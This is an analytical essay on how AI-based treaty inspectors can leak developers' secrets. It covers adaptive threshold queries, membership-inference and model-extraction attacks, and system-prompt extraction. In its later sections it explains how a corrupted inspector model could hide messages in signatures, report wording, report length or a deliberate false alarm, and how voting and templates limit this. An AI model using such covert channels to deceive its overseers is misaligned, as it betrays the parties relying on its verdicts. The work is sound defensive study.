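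That single threshold let outsiders revise several other estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Vladimir Nesov had previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now halved the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, lowered the estimated number of parameters active at any one time from 650 billion to 450 billion, and changed the likely number format and the ratio of training data to model size. These revisions were possible only because of an existing detailed model of Anthropic's prices and hardware. The revised figures are still guesses, and an error elsewhere in the model would make them wrong.

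Companies have also begun to publish their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes these figures as among the most sensitive that leading laboratories hold. OpenAI published them for 13 models on November 22, 2026. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) showed that the logarithmic measure had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The 13 three-digit figures contain at most about 130 bits. Readers could learn from them when OpenAI's progress sped up, but not which methods were responsible.

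The chart Anthropic published in reply also revealed something about its future products. It included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above the best Claude model on sale. Both companies chose to publish, so they presumably thought the benefits outweighed the harm from what they revealed.

### Knowing that a method works

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals learned little more than that the approach worked at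 scale.

Figures published two years later suggest that this was worth knowing. OpenAI's o1 has about the same pretraining loss as its earlier model GPT-4o, but it scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's later o3 reached 149 with a similar loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of its gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of these models but scored only 137. A rival that had put all its effort into pretraining would have missed the larger gain.

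The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1's release, it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. In the paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning.

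In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so the short gap between the two models doesn't show that OpenAI's announcement was the decisive hint. News reports about a reasoning project at OpenAI had also circulated since November 2023. Many outsiders suspected that o1 relied on scoring each step of the reasoning or searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both techniques and reported that neither worked well enough. Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have given DeepSeek far more information than a hint.

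A strong laboratory could therefore match o1 on such a test within about four months of its release, but the record does not show how long DeepSeek would have needed without the announcement. Most likely, the news helped DeepSeek decide where to concentrate its effort, and its earlier work let it act quickly. Wider trends don't settle how much the announcement helped either. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. That was five months before o1's release, so rivals copying o1 cannot have started the acceleration.

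Confirmation from a competitor is especially valuable for methods that work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A rival who tested the design only in small runs might well abandon it. Learning that another company had made it work would replace an experiment 100,000 times as large as those runs.

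### Why a hint may be worth little

Many ideas would reach competitors anyway, because researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and separate teams make the same discovery. A leaked bit only lets a rival learn something sooner than it otherwise would have. If there were an even chance that a new employee would tell the rival which recipe to use before the trials began, the $40 million bit would be worth $20 million.

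A rival with a hint still has to do the engineering, and the hint may not point to any particular method. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos* quotes Anthropic's explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability. The company credited human research and withheld the details as "research-sensitive". Competitors could tell that something had worked, but not whether the main cause was a larger training run, better pretraining or something else. OpenAI's announcement of o1 was more useful to rivals because it named the general approach.

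Even complete evidence can be hard to interpret. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about what it meant. A rival who saw only a one-word verdict would usually know much less.

These objections reduce the value of a leaked hint, but they hardly affect the comparison with weights. If only one such hint in a thousand were useful, the recipe bit would still be worth $40,000 on average, while 80 bits of the weights would be worth at most ten cents. The objections matter more when a developer decides whether to accept an inspection at all, because a secret that competitors will probably learn within months is a weak reason to refuse a check on a serious danger.

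### When the regulated fact is the secret

Careful design can keep an inspector away from the recipe, but some rules are about the secret itself. The treaty in the running example limits the size of a training run, and the developer wants to hide the size of its largest run. Suppose a rival considers 16 sizes equally likely, four of them above the limit. A truthful "pass" rules out those four, which reduces the rival's uncertainty by log2(16/12), or 0.42 bits.

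Any useful inspection must also leak something about compliance. If the requesting party thinks compliance and violation are equally likely, and the inspector errs with probability e (at most one half), the min-entropy leakage about compliance is 1 + log2(1 − e) bits. This is zero only when the verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss.

A truthful "pass" can also reveal that a method works, which can weaken confidence in the compute limit. If everyone knows that a developer has one of the best models, a "pass" on all its runs proves that such a model is possible below the limit. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute had this effect. backslashN called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than one such plan had assumed.

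Legal thresholds can reveal the same information without an inspector. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed starting regulation of large developers at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to IT之家. If a regulator applied both thresholds and published which models exceeded each, anyone could see that the developer's run of 6 × 10^25 operations lay between them.

Rules about methods create a worse problem, because a "fail" may signal that a forbidden method is valuable. One of Cankaya's sample rules forbids "neuralese" architectures, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read, rather than in words. If an inspector reported a violation, everyone who received the report would learn that a leading developer thought the design worth the risk of breaking a treaty. Replacing such rules with a simple compute limit would avoid this, but Cankaya expects that checking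 only totals, such as the number of operations used in training, would not be enough to catch secret AI development.

Anthropic, for example, wrote in its public August 2026 report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for this risk.

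Such a safety test has to establish how much AI speeds up research, which competitors would also like to know. Suppose an inspector had to report whether the speedup exceeded a factor of two. With an estimate of 1.97 and wide uncertainty, the honest answer would have been "unsure". But that answer suggests a figure close to two, so a rival could learn more from it than from a plain "pass" or "fail". Redacting the evidence also did not hide the result. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

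The parties can reduce the harm when they write the rule. They can set the limit well above the usual size of a training run, so that a "pass" would mostly confirm what a rival already expected, but a limit that high restrains fewer developers. They can also delay the verdict until the secret has lost much of its value. A six-month delay would protect most plans for the next release, but it would leave a prohibited training run unreported for six months.

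## What repeated questions can extract

Even when careful drafting limits what a single verdict reveals, a series of verdicts can reveal far more than the rule requires, because the requesting party can use each answer to choose its next question.

### Closing in on a number

In the running example, a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and the developer's largest run took 6 × 10^25. Suppose the treaty partner knows only that the run took between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. It can find the figure by threshold search, asking each time whether the run exceeded a value in the middle of the remaining range. Because the range spans a factor of 1,000, the most useful middle is the geometric mean. The first threshold is about 3.16 × 10^25, which is 31.6 times the bottom of the range, and the top is 31.6 times the threshold.

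| Query | Did the run exceed | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 × 10^25 | Yes | 3.16 × 10^25 to 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.78 × 10^26 | No | 3.16 × 10^25 to 1.78 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 7.50 × 10^25 | No | 3.16 × 10^25 to 7.50 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 4.87 × 10^25 | Yes | 4.87 × 10^25 to 7.50 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 6.04 × 10^25 | No | 4.87 × 10^25 to 6.04 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 6.002 × 10^25 | No | 5.962 × 10^25 to 6.002 × 10^25 |

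After n answers, the top of the remaining range is 1000^(1/2^n) times the bottom. After ten answers the ratio is 1.0068, so the partner knows the size of the run to within about 0.7%.

The third answer proves that the developer complied, since it puts the run below 7.5 × 10^25. The remaining seven queries help only a competitor. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one value among 1,024, so the same method can also reveal the number of layers in a model or a planned release date. A session of forty queries allows four such searches.

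### Subtraction and rewording

A developer might forbid questions about individual runs and allow only questions about totals. The partner could still ask about total training from January to August and from January to September. Suppose the first total is 8 × 10^25 operations, the second is 1.4 × 10^26, and the developer carried out only one run in September. Subtracting the first total from the second, a technique called differencing, gives the size of that run. Ten queries are enough to estimate each total to within 0.7%, so with twenty queries the partner can estimate the size of the September run to within about 2.5% without asking about it directly.

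Sometimes two verdicts are enough to reveal a secret. Suppose the partner asks whether the training data includes licensed medical records, and the answer is yes. It then asks whether any of those records come from anyone other than a certain hospital group, and the answer is no. Either question could be part of an ordinary data protection check, but together the answers identify the developer's supplier. Differencing also works over time. If the same question gets different answers in March and April, the partner learns something about what the developer did in between.

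Some developers might ban repeated questions, because repetition lets the asker correct the inspector's mistakes. Suppose the inspector gets one threshold question in ten wrong. All ten answers in a search are then right only 35% of the time. If the partner asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the whole search succeeds 92% of the time, using fifty queries. Averaging also weakens any noise that the inspector adds on purpose. But averaging works only if the mistakes are independent, and an inspector that misreads a log will probably misread it every time.

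A ban on repeats is easy to evade if it only compares the wording of questions. The partner can rephrase "Did the run exceed 5 × 10^25 operations?" as a question about chips and hours, or about electricity. The partner can also ask about the quantities that determine the answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. A filter that blocks further questions about compute therefore also has to catch questions about the model's size and its training data, which together can reveal the same secret.

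### Testing whether an item was in the training data

Some inspections would let the requesting party test the developer's model as well as its records. For instance, the inspector might run the model on a prompt and report only whether the model refused. Computer scientists call such an answer a hard label and have studied what an outsider can learn about a model from hard labels alone.

Some of this work studies membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. This can matter even when the attacker already has the item. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person had cancer. For an AI developer, the secret might be that it trained on a certain publisher's books or on the outputs of a rival's model.

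Early attacks used the model's confidence scores, which tend to be higher for examples it was trained on. Many defences therefore hid or distorted these scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can manage without them. The attack measures how much the target image has to change before the model gives it a different label. It starts from an image that the model labels differently, then moves along the boundary between the two labels, searching for the point closest to the target. If that point is far away, the target was probably in the training data. The attacker decides what counts as far by training a similar model on known data.

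On a model trained with 30,000 small photographs, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, about the same as the attack that used confidence scores (88.1%). Half of the test images had been in the training data, so guessing would have scored 50%. But the model was an easy target, because simply assuming that it had trained on every image it classified correctly and on none of the others already scored 83.5%. That score means the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones.

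In a test on a smaller model, the attack took about 2,500 queries per image. A combination of methods did better with about 12,500, and fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the simple rule by four percentage points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the cost at about 25 cents an image and doubted that limits on queries would help, because an attacker can open several accounts. A treaty partner can't create new identities as easily, but it can share answers with its allies.

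They also tested MemGuard, a defence that alters the confidence scores but never the label. On a model trained on shopping records, MemGuard reduced the confidence attack's accuracy from 86.1% to 50%, no better than guessing. A simpler label-only attack, which adds random changes to the record and counts how often the label stays the same, used 10,000 queries and was 87.4% accurate with or without the defence. Reducing an inspector's output to one word therefore doesn't stop it from leaking information, though it may force an attacker to ask many more questions.

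### Membership inference on language models

These attacks work much less well on large language models, which usually process each piece of text only once or a few times in initial training. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier label-only methods on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The methods had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it.

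The PETAL attack gives the model the beginning of a passage and asks for the next token. It then adds the true next token and asks again, until the end of the passage. A small public program measures how close each of the model's tokens is in meaning to the true one. The attacker uses a separate open model to convert this closeness into an estimate of the probability the target model gave the true token. If the passage as a whole seems to have been easy to predict, the attack classifies it as training data.

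PETAL needs about one query for each token, so the 32-word passages in the main tests take roughly forty queries each, which would use up a whole session under Rowstron's example cap. Its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64 on four open models, 0.61 on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.67 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. With a quarter of the queries, the AUC on Pythia fell from 0.64 to 0.57. These tests treated older Wikipedia text as training data and newer text as unseen, so part of the AUC may come from detecting the age of the text.

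Even the better scores would be of limited use to a rival who wanted to be sure about one document. When He and colleagues set the attack to flag only 1% of unseen passages, it caught 4.9% of the passages that Pythia had trained on. If half of the suspected passages had really been in the training data, a flagged passage would have an 83% chance of being one of them, but the attack would miss more than 95% of them. Results varied greatly with the material. On a second set of texts, which avoids the difference in age, the AUC was 0.87 for computer code and 0.54 for ordinary web pages. The attack also scored 0.87 on a medical model that a developer had trained further on a small, specialised dataset. A developer's proprietary code and specialised data may therefore be more exposed than the web text that makes up most of a large dataset.

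*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) looks for traces of a person or an organisation instead of a passage, using a method that borrows from police interviewing. The attacker gives the model a target name, with up to 20 related names as clues (25 for an organisation), and asks who or what the target is. The attacker then repeats the question with the clues reordered, some removed or false ones added. A model trained on text about the target should keep giving similar answers, while one that was not will make up something different each time.

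With at most 25 queries per name, the method reached an AUC of 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations on OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with public training data. When set to flag only 1% of unseen names, the best version caught 72.5% of the people but only 26.5% of the organisations. The version with the highest AUC caught only 26.5% of the people at that setting, so a high AUC does not guarantee that an attack catches many names when few false alarms are allowed.

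The test was also easier than a real investigation would be. Zhu and Yang made up their unseen people by joining half of one real name to half of another, and took the clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages. The output of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes described the clues as looking like a random collection, so the method may be partly detecting nonsense. An investigator would need to distinguish real people who were in the training data from real people who were not, and the experiment did not test that.

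In both studies, "label-only" means that the attacker sees the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry almost 16 bits, and the answers in Zhu and Yang's experiments could be up to 256 tokens long. An inspector that replies only true or false reveals at most one bit per answer, so neither attack would work on it with as few queries.

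### Copying a model from its labels

A more ambitious attacker wants the model's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can in principle recover them from labels alone. It works on networks made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it can switch on or off as the input changes.

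The attack begins with a kind of threshold search:

1. The attacker finds two inputs with different labels, such as "dog" and "car", and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it has a point almost exactly on the boundary between the labels.
2. It moves along the boundary, which is flat until some neuron switches on or off. There the boundary bends.
3. It measures the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend. This gives most of the information needed to calculate that neuron's weights.
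4. It finds another bend caused by the same neuron and combines the two to get the rest. The result is correct except for its scale, which doesn't matter, and its sign, which does.
5. To find the sign, it measures how far it can move from the bend in each direction before another neuron switches. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the first neuron is on. The attacker repeats this at many bends and takes a majority vote.
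6. Once it knows all the neurons in one layer, it removes their effect and starts on the next.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of neurons. The best earlier attack that used only labels took exponential time and had succeeded on networks of at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights, usually to 18 or more bits of precision, and got every sign right. The two stages took about 16 hours and 8.5 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores.

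Carlini and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately and did not steal a network from start to finish. When working on one layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the directions of the boundary from the network itself instead of measuring them with queries, and they left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron. That step alone would have taken weeks without further improvements. The results are still good evidence that each step works.

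A complete attack would need roughly 250 billion queries. The classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input, and measuring the direction of the boundary at one point requires a separate search for almost every one of them. At 40 queries a search, the two measurements at each bend would take about 250,000 queries, and Carlini and colleagues' figures suggest there are about a million bends. Rowstron's inspector took about a minute per query, so it would need more than 400,000 years to answer them all.

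The attack also depends on demanding assumptions. The attacker must know how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each, and must be able to submit any numbers as input, including ones that correspond to no real image. The network must calculate very precisely, and every neuron must be connected to all the neurons in the previous layer. Large language models take tokens as input and have a more complicated structure, so the method does not apply to them in its current form.

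### Neurons that almost never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questions whether the attack stays polynomial in deeper networks. To find a neuron, the attack needs at least two points where that neuron switches between on and off. Some neurons are on for almost every input. If a neuron turns off for only one input in a billion, the attacker may have to try about a billion inputs to see it turn off once.

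Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The probability that a layer's least changeable neuron would switch fell exponentially with depth. They collected a million bends and found that the attack discovered each neuron at a rate proportional to how often it switched. The number of queries needed to find every neuron can therefore grow exponentially with depth. Carlini and colleagues had tested only four hidden layers and considered such neurons rare.

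An attacker can't leave out a neuron that is always on, because its output affects everything that follows. When Ito and colleagues omitted one such neuron from the ninth layer, their estimates for the tenth layer were wrong, and collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point. Neurons that are always off can be left out because they contribute nothing.

The objection is less reassuring for a developer than it seems. Ito and colleagues also propose a workaround, in which the attacker infers the missing neuron from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The copy may behave differently from the original when that neuron switches, but this almost never happens, and a thief who wants a working model does not need an exact one. Depth makes a perfect copy very hard to extract, but a nearly perfect one may be easier.

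### Bits per query

If a secret takes B bits to identify and each answer reveals b bits on average, the asker needs at least B/b queries on average. Halving the leakage therefore doubles the minimum number of queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, October 2025) derives a similar relation for attacks on language models, where the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the bits each response leaks about the attacker's target.

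They tested it partly by trying to make models reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Across all their experiments, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. Similarly, a rival could need far fewer questions if an inspector explains its verdicts.

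The relation shows why routine compliance checks are a poor way to learn a secret. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely training configurations, ten of which break the rule, a verdict leaks about 0.08 bits. Identifying the configuration takes 10 bits, so a rival would need more than 120 verdicts like that one. If the rival can choose questions that divide the remaining configurations in half, it needs only ten verdicts.

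B/b is a minimum, and many attacks need far more. The relation also counts only bits about the secret itself, which can be a tiny part of the information in an answer:

| Method | What the asker learns | Queries | Most bits in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold search | The size of a run to within 0.7% | 10 | 1 |
| Distance to the boundary | Whether an image was probably in the training data | About 2,500 | 3.3, for ten labels |
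| PETAL | Weak evidence that a passage was in the training data | One per token | Almost 16 |
| Extraction from labels | 935,370 parameters | Roughly 250 billion | 3.3, for ten labels |

In the attack on images, the attacker receives up to 8,300 bits of labels but learns at most one bit about membership. Almost all the information in those labels is about how the model classifies the altered pictures. Extraction is similarly wasteful. At 18 bits each, the parameters that Carlini and colleagues recovered total about 17 million bits, so about five million perfectly informative labels would be enough. The estimate of 250 billion is 50,000 times as high. Threshold search wastes nothing because every question is about the secret.

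### Thousands of labels or a few direct questions

The figures for label-only attacks are partly reassuring. Forty queries in an inspection would be far too few for a 2,500-query attack on a single image, let alone for extracting a model. The attacks on image classifiers also rely on the model always giving the same answer to the same input. An inspector that gave one wrong answer in a hundred would spoil about a third of 40-step searches. Rowstron's inspector was much less consistent than that on loosely worded questions.

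But an image classifier can only identify what a picture shows, so its attackers need thousands of queries to infer the secret indirectly. If an inspector understands language and can search the developer's files, the requesting party can ask it directly whether the training data includes a certain publisher's books. One truthful answer provides more certainty than PETAL could with hundreds of queries.

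Questions in ordinary language also make it easy to divide any set of possibilities in half, for example by asking whether the developer uses one of the first eight training recipes on a list of 16. Repeated halving finds the recipe in four questions, while trying the recipes one at a time would take 8.4 on average. The rival doesn't need to understand the code either, because the inspector reads it and decides which description fits, as it did in Rowstron's audits.

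An inspector might refuse a question as blunt as the one about recipes. It would have more trouble refusing a threshold search, because every question in the search sounds like a compliance check. This is a reason for the two parties to agree on the questions beforehand.

The label-only attacks become relevant again when the inspector tests the developer's model on inputs that the requesting party has chosen. If a safety test contains 5,000 prompts and the inspector reports pass or fail for each one, the requesting party gets 5,000 labels, twice as many as Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed for one image. Both sides may regard this as a single test, and a cap of forty queries would not prevent it if the whole test counted as one query.

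## Fixed verdicts, written reports and messages hidden in the choice of output

When an inspector reports "fail", the treaty partner will want to know which training run broke the limit and how the inspector could tell. An inspector allowed to answer only "pass" or "fail" cannot explain this. Each added detail makes the answer more useful for enforcing the treaty, but it also reveals more and gives a dishonest inspector more ways to hide a message.

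### Four kinds of output

Suppose the inspector in the running example has searched 100,000 files and found a run above the limit of 10^26 operations. It could release a bare verdict, a grade for how serious the breach is, the number of a file that proves it, or a written report. As before, the output can leak at most log2(number of possible outputs) bits. The table assumes a report of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000.

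| Output | Ceiling in bits | What the treaty partner can do about a breach | Where a message could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | Demand an explanation | Borderline cases and false answers |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | Respond in proportion | The choice between neighbouring grades |
| Pass, or the number of an offending file | 16.6 | Ask to examine that file | The choice among several offending files |
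| Report of 1,000 tokens | About 15,600 | Judge the evidence and the reasoning | Wording, order and level of detail |

A file number adds fewer than 17 bits to the inspector's output and helps enforcement a great deal, because both sides can then argue about the same piece of evidence and the developer can show that the inspector misread it. File names can be secret, as when a folder is named after an unreleased product, so the developer should number the files at random and keep the list that matches numbers to names.

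The ceiling covers every possible output, including a report made of gibberish. To send a message unnoticed, the inspector needs at least two outputs that would both look right. If a run plainly exceeded the limit, only "fail" looks right, so the inspector cannot hide anything without giving a false answer. But if 64 files each prove the breach, the inspector can name any of them, and its choice can carry 6 bits. The parties can remove this freedom by requiring the inspector to name the offending file with the lowest number.

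A written report leaves far more room for hidden messages than a fixed verdict does. An inspector and its accomplice could agree beforehand on a long list of word pairs, in which "exceeded" stands for 1, "went over" for 0, and so on. If the inspector had such a choice at one token in four, a 1,000-token report could hide 250 bits, nearly enough for a 256-bit key. The order of ten findings can carry another 21.8 bits, because ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders. A confidence score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, about half of them in the last digit, which hardly matters to an honest reader. Fixed templates, alphabetical order and a few broad confidence bands would remove much of this room, but they would also make the report more like a list of fixed verdicts.

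### Simmons and the missile count

The idea that an honest-looking message can carry a second one in the sender's free choices came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the messages from the silos only if they carried digital signatures that the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden messages, and he called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000, and the Soviet Union could have targeted the missiles if it knew where they were.

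The treaty background of this story is uncertain, though this does not affect the mathematics. Retellings often place the scheme under SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement, and describe 100 Minuteman missiles moving among the silos. But SALT II did not cut the Minuteman force to 100, and moving missiles among many shelters resembles American plans for a different missile, the MX. An earlier account, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), mentions systems for verifying a nuclear test ban but no missile count.

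In Simmons's setting, a device on a host's territory sends messages to a receiver abroad, and the host reads every message before it leaves. In an AI inspection, the inspector corresponds to the device, the requesting party to the receiver, and the inspected party to the host.

The receiver needs to know that a message is genuine, so the device adds expected content to the message before encrypting it. In Simmons's example, the message is 48 bits long and the device adds 16 zeros. There are 2^64 possible encrypted messages, but only 2^48 of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A forger who picks one at random therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. The host holds a key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can check the content but cannot forge messages.

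To hide one bit, the device uses two secret encryption keys instead of one. Each message now has two valid encrypted forms, and both decrypt under the host's key to the text the host expects. The device uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the text each way and sees which version arrived.

The hidden bit makes forgery easier. It doubles the number of valid encrypted messages to 2^49, so a forger now succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. In general, a message with r bits of authentication can hide l bits if the parties accept only r − l bits of protection against forgery. Hiding the ten bits that identify a silo would leave six bits of protection, so one forgery in 64 would succeed. The host cannot easily notice the change because it doesn't know which encrypted messages are valid. Simmons showed that detecting the channel can be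 as hard as breaking the cipher.

Digital signatures made hidden messages much cheaper. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret key u and picks a fresh random number t for each message m. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y, where p is a public prime number, w is a public base and

x = w^t (mod p), and m = ux + ty (mod p − 1).

Anyone can check the signature without knowing u or t. But an accomplice who knows u can rearrange the second equation to get t = (m − ux)/y (mod p − 1), if y has an inverse. The signer can therefore use a secret message as t instead of a random number. With p = 23, w = 5, u = 6 and m = 11, a signer who wants to send the number 7 calculates x = 17 and y = 9, and the accomplice recovers (11 − 6 × 17)/9 = 7 (mod 22). The hidden message can be as long as the open one, and it doesn't weaken protection against outside forgers because the scheme already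 included a random number. However, the accomplice can now forge signatures too. Simmons reported that by 1998 the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in one signature.

### Signatures and the encrypted report in Agentic Witnessing

These findings apply directly to Rowstron's prototype, in which the inspector signs a certificate for every verdict using the Ed25519 signature scheme. Each signature contains a number of about 252 bits that plays the same role as t. If someone had altered the signing program, forty certificates could carry about 10,000 hidden bits, compared with the prototype's ceiling of 80. Standard Ed25519 calculates this number from the key and the message, so the signer has no choice, but someone checking a signature cannot tell whether the signer followed that rule.

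Attestation is a good defence here because the signing program is short, ordinary software. Both parties can read it and confirm that the sealed hardware is running the version they read. They could also choose a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message and key. Neither measure stops the language model from hiding bits in its choice of verdict.

The prototype's encrypted final report, which can later serve as evidence in court, is a bigger gap. Rowstron's 80-bit ceiling covers only verdicts, but the requesting party can also see the report's length. The inspector writes the report freely, so a corrupted inspector could add a few sentences to make the length encode a secret.

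If the encryption program is also corrupt, the hidden information can be as large as the whole file. The inspector could encrypt a copy of the secret under the accomplice's key and append it. An inspected party should therefore insist that every report be padded to the same length, or keep the report and give the requesting party only a short fingerprint of it, which would still prove later that nobody had changed the text. A corrupt inspector could reword its report until the fingerprint began with the bits it wanted, but each extra bit would double the number of attempts, and 20 bits would take about a million.

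### A false alarm as a signal

Both sides can study a model with public weights, but the developer can also use its own copy to search for text that tricks the inspector into approving anything. Private weights make this search harder, but then at least one side has to trust a model it cannot examine. If that model secretly worked for the treaty partner, it could check whether the developer uses a certain training technique, then report "pass" if it doesn't and an unrelated violation if it does. The developer might disprove the accusation on appeal, but the partner would already know about the technique.

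Even a loss of a few bits can reveal the training recipe. In a session of forty checks, the position of a single false alarm can carry 5.4 bits, more than the four needed to identify one of the 16 recipes. For example, an alarm on the seventh check could mean that the developer uses the seventh recipe. The alarm need not look suspicious, because an honest inspector that raises a false alarm on 1% of checks will raise at least one in about a third of such sessions.

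Another response is to let several models vote. Five companies in five countries could each supply a model, and a simple program could release only the majority verdict. One disloyal model could then change the result only if the other four split evenly. On a clear question, where each honest model errs independently 1% of the time, this would happen about once in 1,700 checks.

The requesting party can weaken this protection by asking borderline questions. Suppose each of the four honest models is as likely to say "pass" as "fail". The majority then agrees with the disloyal model 69% of the time, compared with 50% if its vote had no effect. By Shannon's measure, the disloyal model can send up to 0.10 bits per verdict, or about 4 bits over forty queries. An accomplice would often misread a message sent this way, so voting still helps, but it works best when the questions have clear answers.

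The program must also keep the vote count secret. If four honest models vote "pass", the disloyal one can decide whether the count is five to zero or four to one, so revealing the count would let it send a full bit with every query.

The protection also depends on the five models being independent. If all five companies built their products on the same open model, a hidden behaviour in that model could reach every voter. Voting also makes subtle violations harder to catch. If each model has an independent 40% chance of noticing a violation, the majority catches 32% of cases, whereas with an 80% chance each, it catches 94%.

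Majority voting suits fixed verdicts because identical answers are easy to count. Reports written by five models would almost never match word for word. One model could write a report and the others could vote on whether each sentence was true and necessary, but the writer would still choose the words and could hide a message in them.

### Measuring a hidden message

Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking content. Traditional detectors look for statistical differences between a suspicious text and a collection of innocent ones. This is difficult with language models, because nobody can be sure which of their past texts were innocent, and a good code leaves no visible trace. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking instead at what a text enables its readers to do.

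They compare a Receiver, who may know the code, with a Sentinel of similar ability who does not. Both perform a task with and without the text. If I_rec is the improvement in the Receiver's score and I_sen is the improvement in the Sentinel's, the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing Δ by I_rec gives a normalised gap, which is 1 when only the Receiver benefits. Suppose an inspector's report secretly encodes which of 16 training recipes a developer uses. Without the report, the Receiver and the Sentinel each guess correctly 6.25% of the time. If the Receiver is always right after reading it and the Sentinel does no better, the gap is 93.75 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1.

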